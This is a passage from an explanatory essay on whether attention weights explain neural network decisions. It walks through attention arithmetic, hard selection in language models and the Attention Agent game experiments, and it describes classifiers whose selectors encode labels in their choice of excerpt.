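# Attention as a restriction on a model's input, and whether attention weights explain its decisions

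## What is attention, and what would it mean for it to explain a decision?

Attention is a component of neural networks that computes a weighted average over the parts of an input, such as the words of a sentence or the regions of an image. The network represents each part as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and computes new weights for each input. The average is also a vector, and later parts of the network use it to produce an output, such as the next word of a translation, a caption, or a label like "negative review". Attention became widely used in machine translation in the mid-2010s and is now the central component of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

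Attention weights are easy to extract and display as a heatmap over the input. People have concluded from them both that attention narrows what an output can depend on and that the weights show what the network used. These are different claims, and seeing why takes a little arithmetic.

### The weighted average, step by step

Early neural translation systems compressed the whole source sentence into one vector of fixed length and wrote the translation from that vector. Their quality dropped sharply as sentences got longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector for every source word instead. Before each word of the translation, their network averages those vectors anew:

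1. It compares each source word's vector with a query, a vector that summarises the translation so far, and gets one score per word.
2. It turns the scores into attention weights with the softmax function: raise e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divide each result by the total. The weights are never negative and they sum to 1.
3. It multiplies each word's value vector, the content that the word contributes, by the word's weight, and adds up the results.

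A small network inside the larger one computes the scores, and training adjusts both networks together, so nobody has to label which English word corresponds to which French word.

Suppose the network is translating "the man slept" and is about to write the first French word. French has several words for "the", and the right one here is *l'*, because *homme* begins with a silent h. The translator therefore needs something from "man" as well as from "the", which is the point that Bahdanau and colleagues made with the same phrase. With invented scores and value vectors of two numbers each, the computation goes like this:

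| Word | Score | e to the score | Weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (1, 0) | (0.665, 0) |
| man | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.98) |
| slept | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (2, 0) | (0.18, 0) |
| Total | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | (0.845, 0.98) |

The attention step outputs only the vector (0.845, 0.98). If the second number is the evidence for *l'*, all of that evidence comes from "man", which has a weight of 0.245, while "the" has the largest weight and adds nothing. The size of a word's contribution therefore depends on its value vector as well as its weight. The weight is exactly the rate at which the output changes with the word's value vector when the scores are fixed. If the second number in the value vector of "the" rose by 0.1 and the scores did not change, the evidence for *l'* would rise by 0.0665.

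### Soft and hard attention

The average in the table is soft attention, which gives every item some weight. Even a word with a very low score gets a tiny weight, because softmax uses e raised to the score, which is above zero for any finite score. Hard attention passes on a chosen subset of the items and discards the rest.

In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) built both soft and hard attention into a network that writes captions for images, with weights over image locations instead of words. They pointed out two ways to read the same weights. Soft attention uses them as shares in a blend of the locations, while hard attention uses them as probabilities for picking one location at random.

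Blending locations and picking one need different training. The standard method adjusts each number inside the network in the direction that reduces the error, which requires the output to change smoothly as the scores change. This works for a blend but not for a pick, because the network either uses a location or leaves it out. Xu and colleagues instead trained the picking network by trial and error. It sampled locations, and training reinforced the choices that made the correct caption more probable.

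Developers of large language models have since adopted hard selection, mainly to save computation on long texts. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a model in which a small "indexer" scores every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) and only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens go on to ordinary soft attention. The indexer is a selector, the part of a model that decides which items to pass on to the reader, the part that works from those items. DeepSeek-AI trained the indexer without trial and error, by teaching it to imitate the main model's attention weights, first with full attention running and then with the selection switched on. The GLM-5 family of models uses the same top-2,048 rule, according to *Multi-layer Indexer* (Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues, 2026), and *LiteTopK* (2026) also lists DeepSeek's later V4.

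This rule discards nothing from a text shorter than 2,048 tokens. On longer texts, each layer makes its own selection, and the selections differ a good deal, so a token that one layer drops may well be selected by the next. Dilbaz and colleagues measured the overlap on real documents. In DeepSeek-V3.2, about 42% of the tokens selected by at least one of two neighbouring layers were selected by both. In GLM-5, the figure was 26%.

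### From one layer to thousands of heads

Much of the debate over attention as explanation concerned networks far simpler than these. It mostly featured text classifiers with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, as Bastings and Filippova (2020) noted in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and updates a running state with each word. The classifier uses one set of attention weights to average these states, then computes its label from the average.

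Even here, a weight on a word's vector is partly a weight on other words. Bahdanau and colleagues ran one recurrent network forwards through the sentence and another backwards, and joined their states, so each word's vector contains information about the whole sentence, but mostly about the nearby words. Such a vector is called a contextualised representation. In a trained translator, the vector at "the" would probably already contain some information about "man". The table above kept the words separate to simplify the arithmetic.

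The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, drops the recurrent network and relies on attention to move information between words. Most of this is self-attention, in which the items of one input score each other. Every word supplies a query, a key that other words' queries score, and a value vector. With the queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, one attention computation is

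softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where QKᵀ holds the score of every query against every key and d is the number of entries in a key. A score here is a dot product: multiply the matching entries of query and key and add them up. Dot products tend to grow with the length of the vectors, and dividing by √d keeps them in a range where training works well.

A transformer layer runs several such computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. The original transformer had eight heads in each attention layer. Its encoder, which reads the source sentence, had six attention layers. Its decoder, which writes the translation, had twelve, six for self-attention and six for attention to the source. That makes 144 heads, each with a separate set of weights for every word it processes. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 7,808 heads, 128 in each of its 61 layers. Each layer also works on the output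 of the layer below, so heads above the lowest layer average representations that already combine information from several words. Anyone who wants to read such a model's attention weights first has to choose which ones, or how to combine them.

### The restriction claim and the explanation claim

The restriction claim is that a decision depends only on the items that received attention. Early papers on attention used similar wording. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that their network "chooses a subset of these vectors adaptively", and Xu and colleagues wrote of "selecting a subset". For soft attention this is a figure of speech, because every item receives some weight. Even a small weight doesn't reliably exclude an item, because a large value vector can make up for it.

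With hard attention, the reader receives no vector from a discarded item, which anyone can verify from the design without running the model. For example, the Attention Agent, a small game-playing network, acts on ten patches of an image and discards the others. But the decision may still depend on discarded items, because the selector has to score them before discarding them, and a vector it keeps may already contain information from one it drops.

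One restriction in transformers does hold across layers. Vaswani and colleagues wanted each word of a translation to depend only on the translated words before it, so they set the scores of all later words to minus infinity, the only score for which softmax returns a weight of exactly zero. Every self-attention layer of the decoder applies the same mask, so later words can't influence the result through another layer. The top-2,048 rule doesn't guarantee this, because its selection changes from layer to layer.

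To say that attention weights explain a decision is to claim that items with larger weights mattered more to it. Bahdanau and colleagues already wrote that a weight "reflects the importance" of a word's vector, and used heatmaps to see which source words the network had treated as important. Vaswani and colleagues wrote more cautiously that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) attributed the appeal of this idea to the form of the weights, which are explicit maps from token to token that look rather like a person's reading pattern. They added that researchers rarely stated the assumption behind the maps.

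In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a decision, two things should be true. The weights should agree with other measures of how important each word was. A different set of weights should also lead to a different output; otherwise, both sets have an equal claim to be the explanation. In their experiments, neither expectation held consistently.

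Neither claim implies the other. If the attention in the example were hard, and kept "the" and "man" but discarded "slept", the reader would get nothing from "slept", as the restriction claim requires. But "the" would still get much more weight than "man", although "man" supplies all the evidence for *l'*. Conversely, a soft attention layer might rank every word correctly and exclude none of them.

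### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two properties of explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Checking whether an attention heatmap looks right tests only its plausibility. In an example from Jain and Wallace, a heatmap of a hostile film review highlights the word "waste", which is highly plausible whether or not the network relied on that word.

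Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that explains each of its outputs with a heatmap. The heatmap highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The system would do well in a user study, because users would soon learn to trust the outputs whose explanations look sensible, and so do better with the heatmaps than without them. The heatmaps are useful, and plausible when the output is correct, but what they highlight has no connection with how the system computed its outputs.

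For that reason, Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also held that when researchers call a model interpretable by design, that claim still has to be tested, and they gave attention as an example. They argued against pass-or-fail verdicts because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a critic can always find a counterexample. The practical question, they argued, is how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input.

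### Two yardsticks and their faults

If we can't use human judgement, we need to compare the weights with some measurement of the model itself. Researchers have mostly used two measurements, both of which produce an attribution, a score for each input item's share in the output.

Leave-one-out importance is the change in the output when one item is removed. For a text of n words, it takes n + 1 runs of the model, one on the full text and one without each word. Gradient importance is the sensitivity of the output to a very small change in one item. It takes much less computation, because one run forwards and one backwards through the network give the sensitivity to every word. The model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the output has a slope with respect to each number. Researchers usually combine a word's slopes into a single figure, the length of the vector they form.

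The three-word example shows that these measure different things. Removing "the" while leaving the other scores and value vectors unchanged raises the softmax weight on "man" to 0.731 and the evidence for *l'* from 0.98 to 2.92. Removing "man" lowers the evidence to 0, and removing "slept" raises it only to 1.08. By leave-one-out importance, "the" matters most, but only because it was drawing weight away from "man". Sensitivity to the value vectors also ranks "the" first, at 0.665, since with fixed scores this sensitivity is just the attention weight. Multiplying each sensitivity by the number actually present in the value vector gives 0 for "the" and puts "man" first with 0.98. Bastings and Filippova call this product saliency and distinguish it from sensitivity because a model can be sensitive to a word that contributed nothing this time. Whether the attention weights in the example are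 "right" depends on which of these measures one meant by "mattered".

Each measure of importance can also be wrong. Gradients can miss an input's importance where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x's gradient importance is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1 and not 0.

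Leave-one-out importance can understate how much redundant inputs matter. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, gave the example of a small network whose output increases with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays constant. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 doesn't change the output. Similarly, removing "dull" from a review that calls a film both "dull" and "tedious" may not change the label, because "tedious" is enough to determine it. Removing a word may also produce a text unlike anything in the training data. Bastings and Filippova warned that the output can then change because the input is unusual, not because the missing word was important.

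These faults matter for the comparison with attention because Jain and Wallace used both measures. In Shrikumar and colleagues' network the gradient is also zero, so both measures assign zero importance to each input, even though the two inputs together produced the whole output. Attention weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would disagree with both measures there, and would arguably be the better description.

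## How does the Attention Agent decide from ten patches of an image?

The Attention Agent plays two simple video games. The part that chooses the moves receives only the positions of ten small patches of the screen, not the picture itself. Its input is therefore restricted by construction, but the claim that attention explains its decisions needs more argument. *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) introduced the agent and described policies of this kind (the rules agents use to turn input into moves) as "directly interpretable in pixel space". The idea is that anyone can mark the ten patches on the screen and see what the moves depend on.

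People who concentrate on one thing often miss another in plain sight. This effect, which psychologists call inattentional blindness, inspired the agent's design. The web edition of *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* cites Mack and Rock, who made the stronger claim that people consciously see only what they attend to. Tang and Ha (2020), in *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, suggested that a similar limit could help a machine, because details that never reach the deciding part can't confuse it. The analogy is loose, according to a note in the web edition, because accounts of human attention usually include feedback from higher levels of processing and the agent has none. A driver can choose to look out for a junction, but the agent's selector works from the current frame alone, and the rest of the network can't redirect it.

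### From image to action

One game, CarRacing, shows a car from above on a randomly generated track, and the agent controls the steering, accelerator and brake. The other, DoomTakeCover, is a scene from the shooting game Doom. Monsters at the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the agent can only step left, step right or stand still.

At each step the agent shrinks the current frame to 96 by 96 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value. A window of 7 by 7 pixels then moves over the image four pixels at a time. It fits in 23 positions across and 23 down, which makes 529 patches. Neighbouring patches overlap by three pixels, so one road marking often appears in several of them.

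Each patch is a list of 147 numbers (7 × 7 × 3). The selector turns this list into a query and a key of four numbers each, using two small projections (sets of learned multipliers) that are the same for every patch. It then computes attention weights as a transformer does, except that it divides the scores by the square root of 147, the length of a patch's list, instead of the square root of 4, the length of a key. The result is a 529 by 529 table of attention weights in which each row sums to 1.

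A transformer would now use each row to average value vectors. The Attention Agent has no value vectors and computes no average. Tang and colleagues describe the table as an election instead. Each patch has one vote, which it divides among all the patches, itself included, and the sum of a column is the number of votes that one patch received. With three patches and invented weights, the count looks like this:

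| Vote from | to grass | to kerb | to road |
|---|---|---|---|
| grass | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| kerb | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| road | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

If only one patch could go through, it would be the kerb. In the real agent, the selector passes on the ten patches with the most votes and discards the other 519, though their votes also count in choosing the ten.

For each winning patch, the reader gets only the position of the centre, as two coordinates scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and not the patch's contents. Tang and colleagues mention richer options, such as a summary of the patch's colours or the output of a further network, and say that they chose the coordinates for simplicity. The reader therefore works from 20 numbers per frame, while the shrunken image has 27,648. Each coordinate can take only 23 values, so an ordered list of ten positions carries at most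 about 90 bits, compared with roughly 221,000 bits in the image.

Unusually, the selector chooses patches by their content, and the reader receives only their positions. The selector ignores position because Tang and colleagues left out the positional information that transformers normally add to their inputs, so two identical patches get the same number of votes wherever they are on the screen.

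Pinto and Tavares (2025), who built a variant of the agent in *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects*, explain its ability to drive a car from positions alone by an implicit "agreement" between the selector and the reader, which develop together. If the selector always picks the same kind of thing, such as the edge of the road, the reader can treat every position as a piece of road edge. The order of the list may also help, if one kind of object regularly gets the most votes and so comes first. The reader can also recognise an item with a fixed place, such as the status panel at the bottom of the Doom screen, from its coordinates alone.

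The Attention Agent chooses its actions using a 16-unit long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network. The LSTM carries a state from frame to frame because a single frame doesn't show how anything is moving. A final layer turns this state into the three outputs that each game requires.

### Training by evolution

Picking the top ten patches blocks the standard way of training a network, which requires the output to change smoothly when any parameter (an adjustable number in the network) changes slightly. Suppose the patch in tenth place has 3.10 votes and the eleventh has 3.05. A tiny change to the selector might move these to 3.09 and 3.06. If the rest of the ranking also stays the same, the reader gets the same 20 numbers and makes the same move. A slightly larger change swaps the two patches, and the coordinates jump from one part of the screen to another. The slope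 is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps, so it provides no direction for adjusting the selector.

Unlike Xu and colleagues and DeepSeek-AI, who found ways round the same obstacle, Tang and colleagues gave up gradients altogether. They used an evolution strategy called CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It treats all the parameters of the agent as one long list and maintains a bell-shaped probability distribution over such lists. A generation of training goes as follows:

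1. CMA-ES draws 256 lists from the distribution, each of which defines a complete agent.
2. Every agent plays 16 races, or 5 games of DoomTakeCover, and its average score is its fitness.
3. CMA-ES moves the centre of the distribution towards the lists that scored best. It also adjusts the spread, widening it to explore further or narrowing it when a good solution seems close.

This calculation uses only the scores, so it works even though the steps inside the agent are discontinuous. But the method tracks how every parameter varies with every other. That takes a table of 13 million entries for the Attention Agent, and would take about 22 trillion for an agent with 4.7 million parameters, the size of one of its rivals. Training one CarRacing agent also takes about 8 million races, at 4,096 per generation and 2,000 generations, the figure that Pinto and Tavares give for the original experiments.

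Training keeps a way of selecting patches if the controller can score well with it, whether or not a person would call those patches relevant.

### Size and scores

The agent has 3,667 parameters: 1,184 in the selector and 2,483 in the reader. The selector needs so few because the agent computes its 280,000 attention weights from each image, using the same two projections every time, instead of learning each weight separately. Tang and colleagues compare this to a genome, which specifies rules for building a brain rather than each connection.

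They compared the agent with four other agents. World Model, an earlier agent by Ha and Schmidhuber, learns to compress each frame so that it can reconstruct it, then learns to predict what comes next, and uses both to choose its actions. Risi and Stanley trained all parts of the same architecture together with a genetic algorithm (GA), and later added a second objective that preserves diversity among the candidates (deep innovation protection, or DIP). The fourth agent was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard gradient-based method that trains agents using their scores.

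| Agent | Parameters | CarRacing | DoomTakeCover |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Model | 4,733,485 | 906 ± 21 | 1092 ± 556 |
| GA | 4,733,485 | 903 ± 73 | – |
| DIP | 4,733,485 | – | 824 ± 492 |
| PPO | 445,955 | 865 ± 159 | – |
| Attention Agent | 3,667 | 914 ± 15 | 1125 ± 589 |
| Needed to solve the task | | 900 | 750 |

Tang and colleagues claim that the Attention Agent has "at least 1000x fewer parameters than existing methods". That is right for the three agents with the World Model architecture, which have about 1,290 times as many parameters, but the PPO network has only about 120 times as many. The reduction is entirely in image processing. World Model's controller, the part that chooses the moves, has 867 parameters, fewer than the Attention Agent's reader.

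In CarRacing, the tiles of the track are worth 1,000 points in total, and each step subtracts 0.1. A car that covers the whole track in 860 steps scores 914. In DoomTakeCover, the agent gets a point for every step it survives, up to 2,100. The figures after the ± are standard deviations over 100 test games, so they show how much the score varies from game to game. Scores vary widely in DoomTakeCover, which Tang and colleagues attribute to fireballs that approach from outside the field of view. The standard deviation there is 589, which makes the average over 100 games uncertain by about 59 points, so a lead of 33 points over World Model is very little evidence that the agent plays better.

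The Attention Agent's CarRacing lead over World Model shrank when other researchers tested both agents. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, ran 2 million races and found averages of 903 ± 49 for the Attention Agent and 899 ± 46 for World Model. They were mainly interested in rare, very low scores, which a test of 100 races would almost certainly miss. The Attention Agent scored 150 or less in about one race in 40,000, and World Model in about one in 105,000. These estimates are rough because they rest on only about 50 and 19 such races. The Attention Agent's bad races fell into two distinct groups of track shapes, while World Model's fell into one.

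Pinto and Tavares trained the agent again with half the generations, half the candidates and half the races per candidate. It averaged 889 in CarRacing, just below the threshold, and 959 in Doom, well above it. So the design also works when other researchers train it, though the CarRacing result seems to need close to the full amount of training.

### The tests in altered environments

Tang and colleagues then changed the games and ran the trained agents on them without retraining. In CarRacing they randomly shifted the colours of the road and the grass, put black bars down both sides of the window, or added a red blob at a fixed position relative to the car. They chose changes that would not hide anything critical to the task.

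| Agent | Original | Colours | Bars | Blob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Model | 901 ± 37 | 655 ± 353 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 |
| GA | 859 ± 79 | 442 ± 362 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 505 ± 464 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 |
| Attention Agent | 914 ± 15 | 866 ± 112 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 |

The Attention Agent was compared only with World Model in three modified versions of Doom, which had higher walls, a different floor texture, or a blue sign with text in the upper part of the view. World Model's score fell from 959 to between 218 and 243. The Attention Agent scored 934 with higher walls, 1120 with the new floor and 1035 with the sign. Given how much the Doom scores vary, only its drop with higher walls looks like more than chance.

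Part of this robustness follows from the design. If an altered frame leads the agent to select the same ten patches in the same order, the controller receives the same 20 coordinates and, given the same internal state, makes the same move. A blob or a new floor can hurt performance only by changing which patches are selected or their order. A network that receives every pixel lacks this protection, although it may learn to ignore many of them.

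PPO and GA had evidently learned to ignore the blob. It lowered PPO's score by 10 points, the Attention Agent's by 16 and GA's by 26. Tang and colleagues write that their agent generalises to all the modifications "while the baselines fail", which is too strong for the blob results but fits the results for the colours and the bars much better.

It is also hard to say how much of the advantage comes from attention, because the agents differ in size by a factor of 100 or 1,000, in how they were trained, and in whether the deciding part works from coordinates or from features of the whole image. Tang and colleagues took the PPO agent from the better of two solutions they found online, neither of which had solved the task. They also point out that World Model's vision network learned to reconstruct whole pictures, so it encodes scenery that is useless for driving, and a change in the scenery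 corrupts the encoding. GA has the same architecture without the separate reconstruction training. Neither of these two agents uses attention, yet GA scored 387 points more than World Model with the blob and 509 more with the bars, though 213 fewer with the changed colours.

A cleaner experiment would change only the selector and keep the reader, the training method and the number of parameters the same. It could compare the evolved selector with a fixed rule that always passes on the same ten positions, or with one that passes on the ten patches with the highest contrast. The existing comparison shows that the complete design works well under these changes, but that might be largely because the reader gets only coordinates, however the patches are picked.

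Tang and colleagues acknowledged that their test modifications "are catered to attention-based methods". The modifications changed the scenery, which a good selector discards, but not the objects that matter for the task. The researchers wrote that if those objects were altered, their agent might do as badly as the others or worse.

The agent does fail when the scenery changes more. *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer* (2021) reports that it scored 901 ± 54 on the normal CarRacing track, but averaged between −107 and −56 when each of four pictures replaced the grass. A car that never reached a new tile would get about −100 for a full episode, so this is a near-total failure. The paper also reports results with NetRand, a technique that randomises part of the network at the input to make agents less sensitive to a scene's appearance, placed in front of the selector. The combined agent still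 chose ten patches by vote, but its score rose from −57 to 709 with a picture of Mount Fuji and from −107 to 656 with a Japanese woodblock print. It still failed on a scene from a fighting game (−51) and did poorly on the fourth picture (122). For two of the four backgrounds, then, robustness depended on the selector's input, and choosing only ten patches wasn't enough to provide it.

### What the marked patches show

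On an ordinary track the patches look sensible. Most of them lie along the edge of the road, and they shift to the next turn before the car changes direction. They are mainly on the left, which fits a car that always goes round the circuit anticlockwise. Tang and colleagues also sampled patches by the number of votes they received in 20 test games. The patches with the most votes contained the red and white markers at the turns or, in Doom, fire. Those near the boundary of the top 5% contained road edges or the texture of the walls, and those with hardly any votes were featureless. (The top 5% of 529 is about 26 patches, so the selector would usually discard the ones near that boundary.)

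Unlike a heatmap of soft attention, the marked patches cover everything that the reader receives from the current frame. But a person looking at the screen also sees what is inside the patches, which the reader does not. A white square over a fireball gives the impression that the agent has recognised a fireball and is about to dodge it, when the reader has only a pair of numbers such as (0.6, 0.4). The screen doesn't show what the reader does with those numbers or what it has retained from earlier frames.

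For some failures, the patches show what went wrong. When Tang and colleagues added a fake lane in a different colour beside the real one, the patches moved to the fake lane and the car crossed over and drove on it. When they replaced the grass with a YouTube video of a cat, the patches gathered on the cat's white belly and the car stopped. In both cases, the overlay shows that the reader was getting positions from the wrong object. The selector may have picked the cat's belly because it had learned to give most of its votes to red and white markers. Tang and colleagues concluded from the fake lane test that much of the agent's ability to generalise comes from "attending to the right thing, rather than from logical reasoning".

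The agent's choice of patches in Doom is harder to interpret. Many of the patches are on the fireballs it has to dodge, but others are on the status panel at the bottom of the screen, especially the portrait in the middle, even though the panel has nothing to do with dodging. Tang and colleagues suspect that the agent uses these patches as fixed points from which to estimate the distance to a fireball.

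That may be right, but the anchors aren't strictly necessary. The portrait doesn't move, so its coordinates are constants that the reader could have learned without receiving them as input. The panel patches may instead be filler, because the selector has to return ten patches in every frame, even when there aren't ten useful ones. Pinto and Tavares noticed something like this in their variant, where the selector passed on pieces of wall when there were no fireballs on the screen, and the reader had to learn to ignore those pieces. The overlay looks the same under both explanations, but replacing the panel patches' coordinates with random ones should distinguish them. The score should fall if the reader uses the patches as anchors and stay the same if it ignores them.

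Even the patches on the fireballs may matter less than they seem to. Pinto and Tavares replaced the square patches with connected regions of similar colour and, in one version, passed on the position of only one region per frame. In Doom, this version's selector always picked the rightmost monster and never a fireball, while the player moved left and right in a steady rhythm. The monsters aim at where the player is standing, so constant movement is a decent defence. This version averaged 931 and the retrained Attention Agent averaged 959, a difference well within chance. Pinto and Tavares suggest that the Attention Agent's reader might also rely on rhythmic movement and not use the fireballs' positions, even though its selector passes them on.

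Equal scores can't settle that, because two quite different strategies may be equally good. There is also some evidence against the suggestion. A larger version of Pinto and Tavares's own agent, which passed on ten regions, scored 1193 and seemed to react more to fireballs, so using their positions apparently helps. Still, the suggestion is a useful warning about the overlay. White squares on the fireballs are what a person expects to see, which makes them plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but they would be there whether or not the reader used them.

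### Driving on noise

The strangest results come from a version of CarRacing in which random noise replaces the grass. The agent from the normal game scored −58 ± 12 there, with all its patches on the noise. Tang and colleagues then evolved new agents from scratch in the noisy game. These managed to get round the track, but their performance was mediocre, well short of the 900 points that count as solving the normal game. Their patches too were only ever on the noise and never on the road. Reducing the number of patches did not push them onto the road, and increasing it raised the score:

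| Patches passed on (K) | Score with a noise background |
|---|---|
| 5 | 452 ± 210 |
| 10 | 577 ± 243 |
| 20 | 660 ± 259 |

If only the marked patches mattered, the agent would be ignoring the road, and it would be hard to explain how it stays on the road.

The patches probably show the agent where the road isn't. According to the web edition of *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, the controller appears to have learned to avoid the places where the patches are, and it seems to estimate the lane's position from the number of patches on the left and right of the screen. Both statements are interpretations of the agent's behaviour.

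The design makes this interpretation credible. The selector ignores position, and uniform noise looks the same everywhere, so the selected patches should land roughly at random over the background. None of them land on the road. If the road bends left, it covers more of the left side of the screen and leaves less noise there, so perhaps three of the ten patches fall on the left and seven on the right. A reader that steers towards the side with fewer patches will then correctly turn left.

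The account also explains why more patches help. The reader is in effect estimating a proportion from a small sample, and a larger sample makes the estimate more reliable. If the noise were evenly divided between left and right, the share of patches on the left would typically be off by about 22 percentage points with five patches, 16 with ten and 11 with twenty. The scores also rise from five patches to ten to twenty. This doesn't prove the account, partly because more patches also require a larger reader. With 16 units in each, the twenty-patch version has 1,280 more parameters than the ten-patch version. The scores also vary a lot from race to race.

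It is less clear why evolution never moved the patches to the road, since a selector can find road edges against plain grass in the normal game. Pinto and Tavares found that agents of this type tend to get stuck on an early strategy. Once the reader has adapted to one kind of patch, switching the selector to another kind lowers the score at first, even if the new kind would be better in the long run. An agent that began by avoiding noise could have kept doing so for that reason.

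Mirroring the coordinates, so that every patch on the left reaches the reader as a patch on the right, would test this interpretation directly. If the reader steers away from the patches, the car should then turn the wrong way at the next bend. Feeding in positions from a different race would show how much of the 577 depends on the patches, and how much an agent can get by tending to turn left on an anticlockwise track.

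## If attention discards part of the input, can that part still affect the decision?

A discarded item can still affect a decision by influencing what the selector chooses, as the road seems to have done for the Attention Agents that drove on noise. Writing the selector and the reader as two functions shows what hard attention guarantees.

Let x be the whole input. The selector s chooses a set of items, S = s(x). The reader r works from that set and from the contents of its items, written x_S:

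decision = r(S, x_S), where S = s(x)

The reader needs S as well as x_S because the same content can mean different things in different positions. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives the example of a patient's vital signs. A heart rate above 110 can occur in a healthy person, but a temperature of 110°F is almost always fatal.

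If S stays fixed, changing a discarded item changes neither of the reader's inputs, so the decision can't change. But the selector computes S from all of x, so changing a discarded item can change S, which can change the decision.

### A selector that gives the answer away

Suppose a classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, and every review contains both "the" and "a". The selector reads the whole review, then passes only "the" to the reader if the review is positive and only "a" if it is negative. The reader has learned which label each word stands for.

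| Review | Word passed on | Reader's output |
|---|---|---|
| The film is a delight | the | positive |
| The film is a bore | a | negative |
| The film is a bore, with the choice fixed at "the" | the | positive |

The reader is always right as long as the selector judges the reviews correctly. The reader receives only the highlighted word, so any test of the reader alone would find that it relied on "the". But the label depends on "delight" or "bore", which the selector discarded, so the highlight accurately shows what the reader used without explaining the decision.

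Puli and colleagues turned this kind of case into a definition. A selection encodes the answer if the fact that the selector chose these items says more about the label than the contents of the items do:

P(label | x_S, the selector chose S) ≠ P(label | x_S)

If half the reviews are positive and all of them contain "the", knowing that a review contains "the" leaves the probability that it is positive at 50%. But if the selector chose "the" from that review, the probability is 100%. The increase comes entirely from the review's other words, which the reader never received.

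Discarded input can still affect the decision in three ways. The first is through the choice of S. The second is through contextualised representations. If the selector passes on vectors that a network has already computed from the whole text, the vector for "the" may contain information about "delight", which the reader can use even when S is fixed. The third is through memory or other layers, which may have received an item that the current selection leaves out.

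### Classifiers that read an excerpt

Several research groups have built text classifiers that choose an excerpt and then predict the label from the excerpt alone. In an early example, *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) used one network to select words and another to predict the label from only those words. The two networks were trained together, without annotations showing which words mattered, and with penalties for long or scattered excerpts. The aim was a short excerpt that was sufficient for the prediction.

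In the toy case, "the" and "a" are also short and sufficient. Joint training rewards any excerpt from which this particular reader can recover the label, so the selector can use arbitrary words as a code for the label. Such a code scores as well as selecting real evidence, and often better because it needs fewer words.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that discarded input can affect the decision in practice. They first proved that under joint training with a penalty on the number of items selected, the best solution passes on at most one item. This holds if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many input items as possible labels. The selector then classifies the input itself and encodes the label in its choice of item.

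They then tested existing methods on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. With a method called L2X, the selector passed on a single pixel, and the reader named the correct digit for 96.0% of the images, compared with 97.8% for a model that received the whole image. One pixel's brightness can't identify a digit that accurately, but the selector can encode the digit in the pixel's position, since there are 784 positions and only ten digits.

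To detect such codes, Jethani and colleagues trained an independent reader, EVAL-X, on random sets of pixels. A random choice carries no message about the digit, so EVAL-X could learn only what the pixels themselves reveal. They gave it the selections made by L2X and three other methods:

| Method | Training of the reader | Accuracy with its own reader | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | together with the selector | 96.0% | 11.4% |
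| INVASE | together with the selector | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | together with the selector | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | on random sets of pixels | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so L2X's pixels were nearly useless to a model that hadn't learned the code. For some 1s and 7s, BASE-X passed on only a few pixels or none, so even an empty selection can indicate a digit.

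The figure of 11.4% isn't an exact measure of what one pixel reveals, because EVAL-X trained on about half the pixels at a time (roughly 392) and would almost never have received just one. But accuracy also fell on chest X-rays, where the selections were larger. L2X's own reader was right for 75.0% of the images and EVAL-X for 54.0%, which is close to chance because about half of the patients had an enlarged heart.

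### Does separate training prevent a code?

If the selector and reader develop a code by training together, an obvious remedy is to train them separately. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) does this with a method called FRESH. One model learns to classify full texts, and its attention weights or gradients give every word a score. A simple rule keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, up to a fixed share of the text. A second model, the reader, then trains on these excerpts alone.

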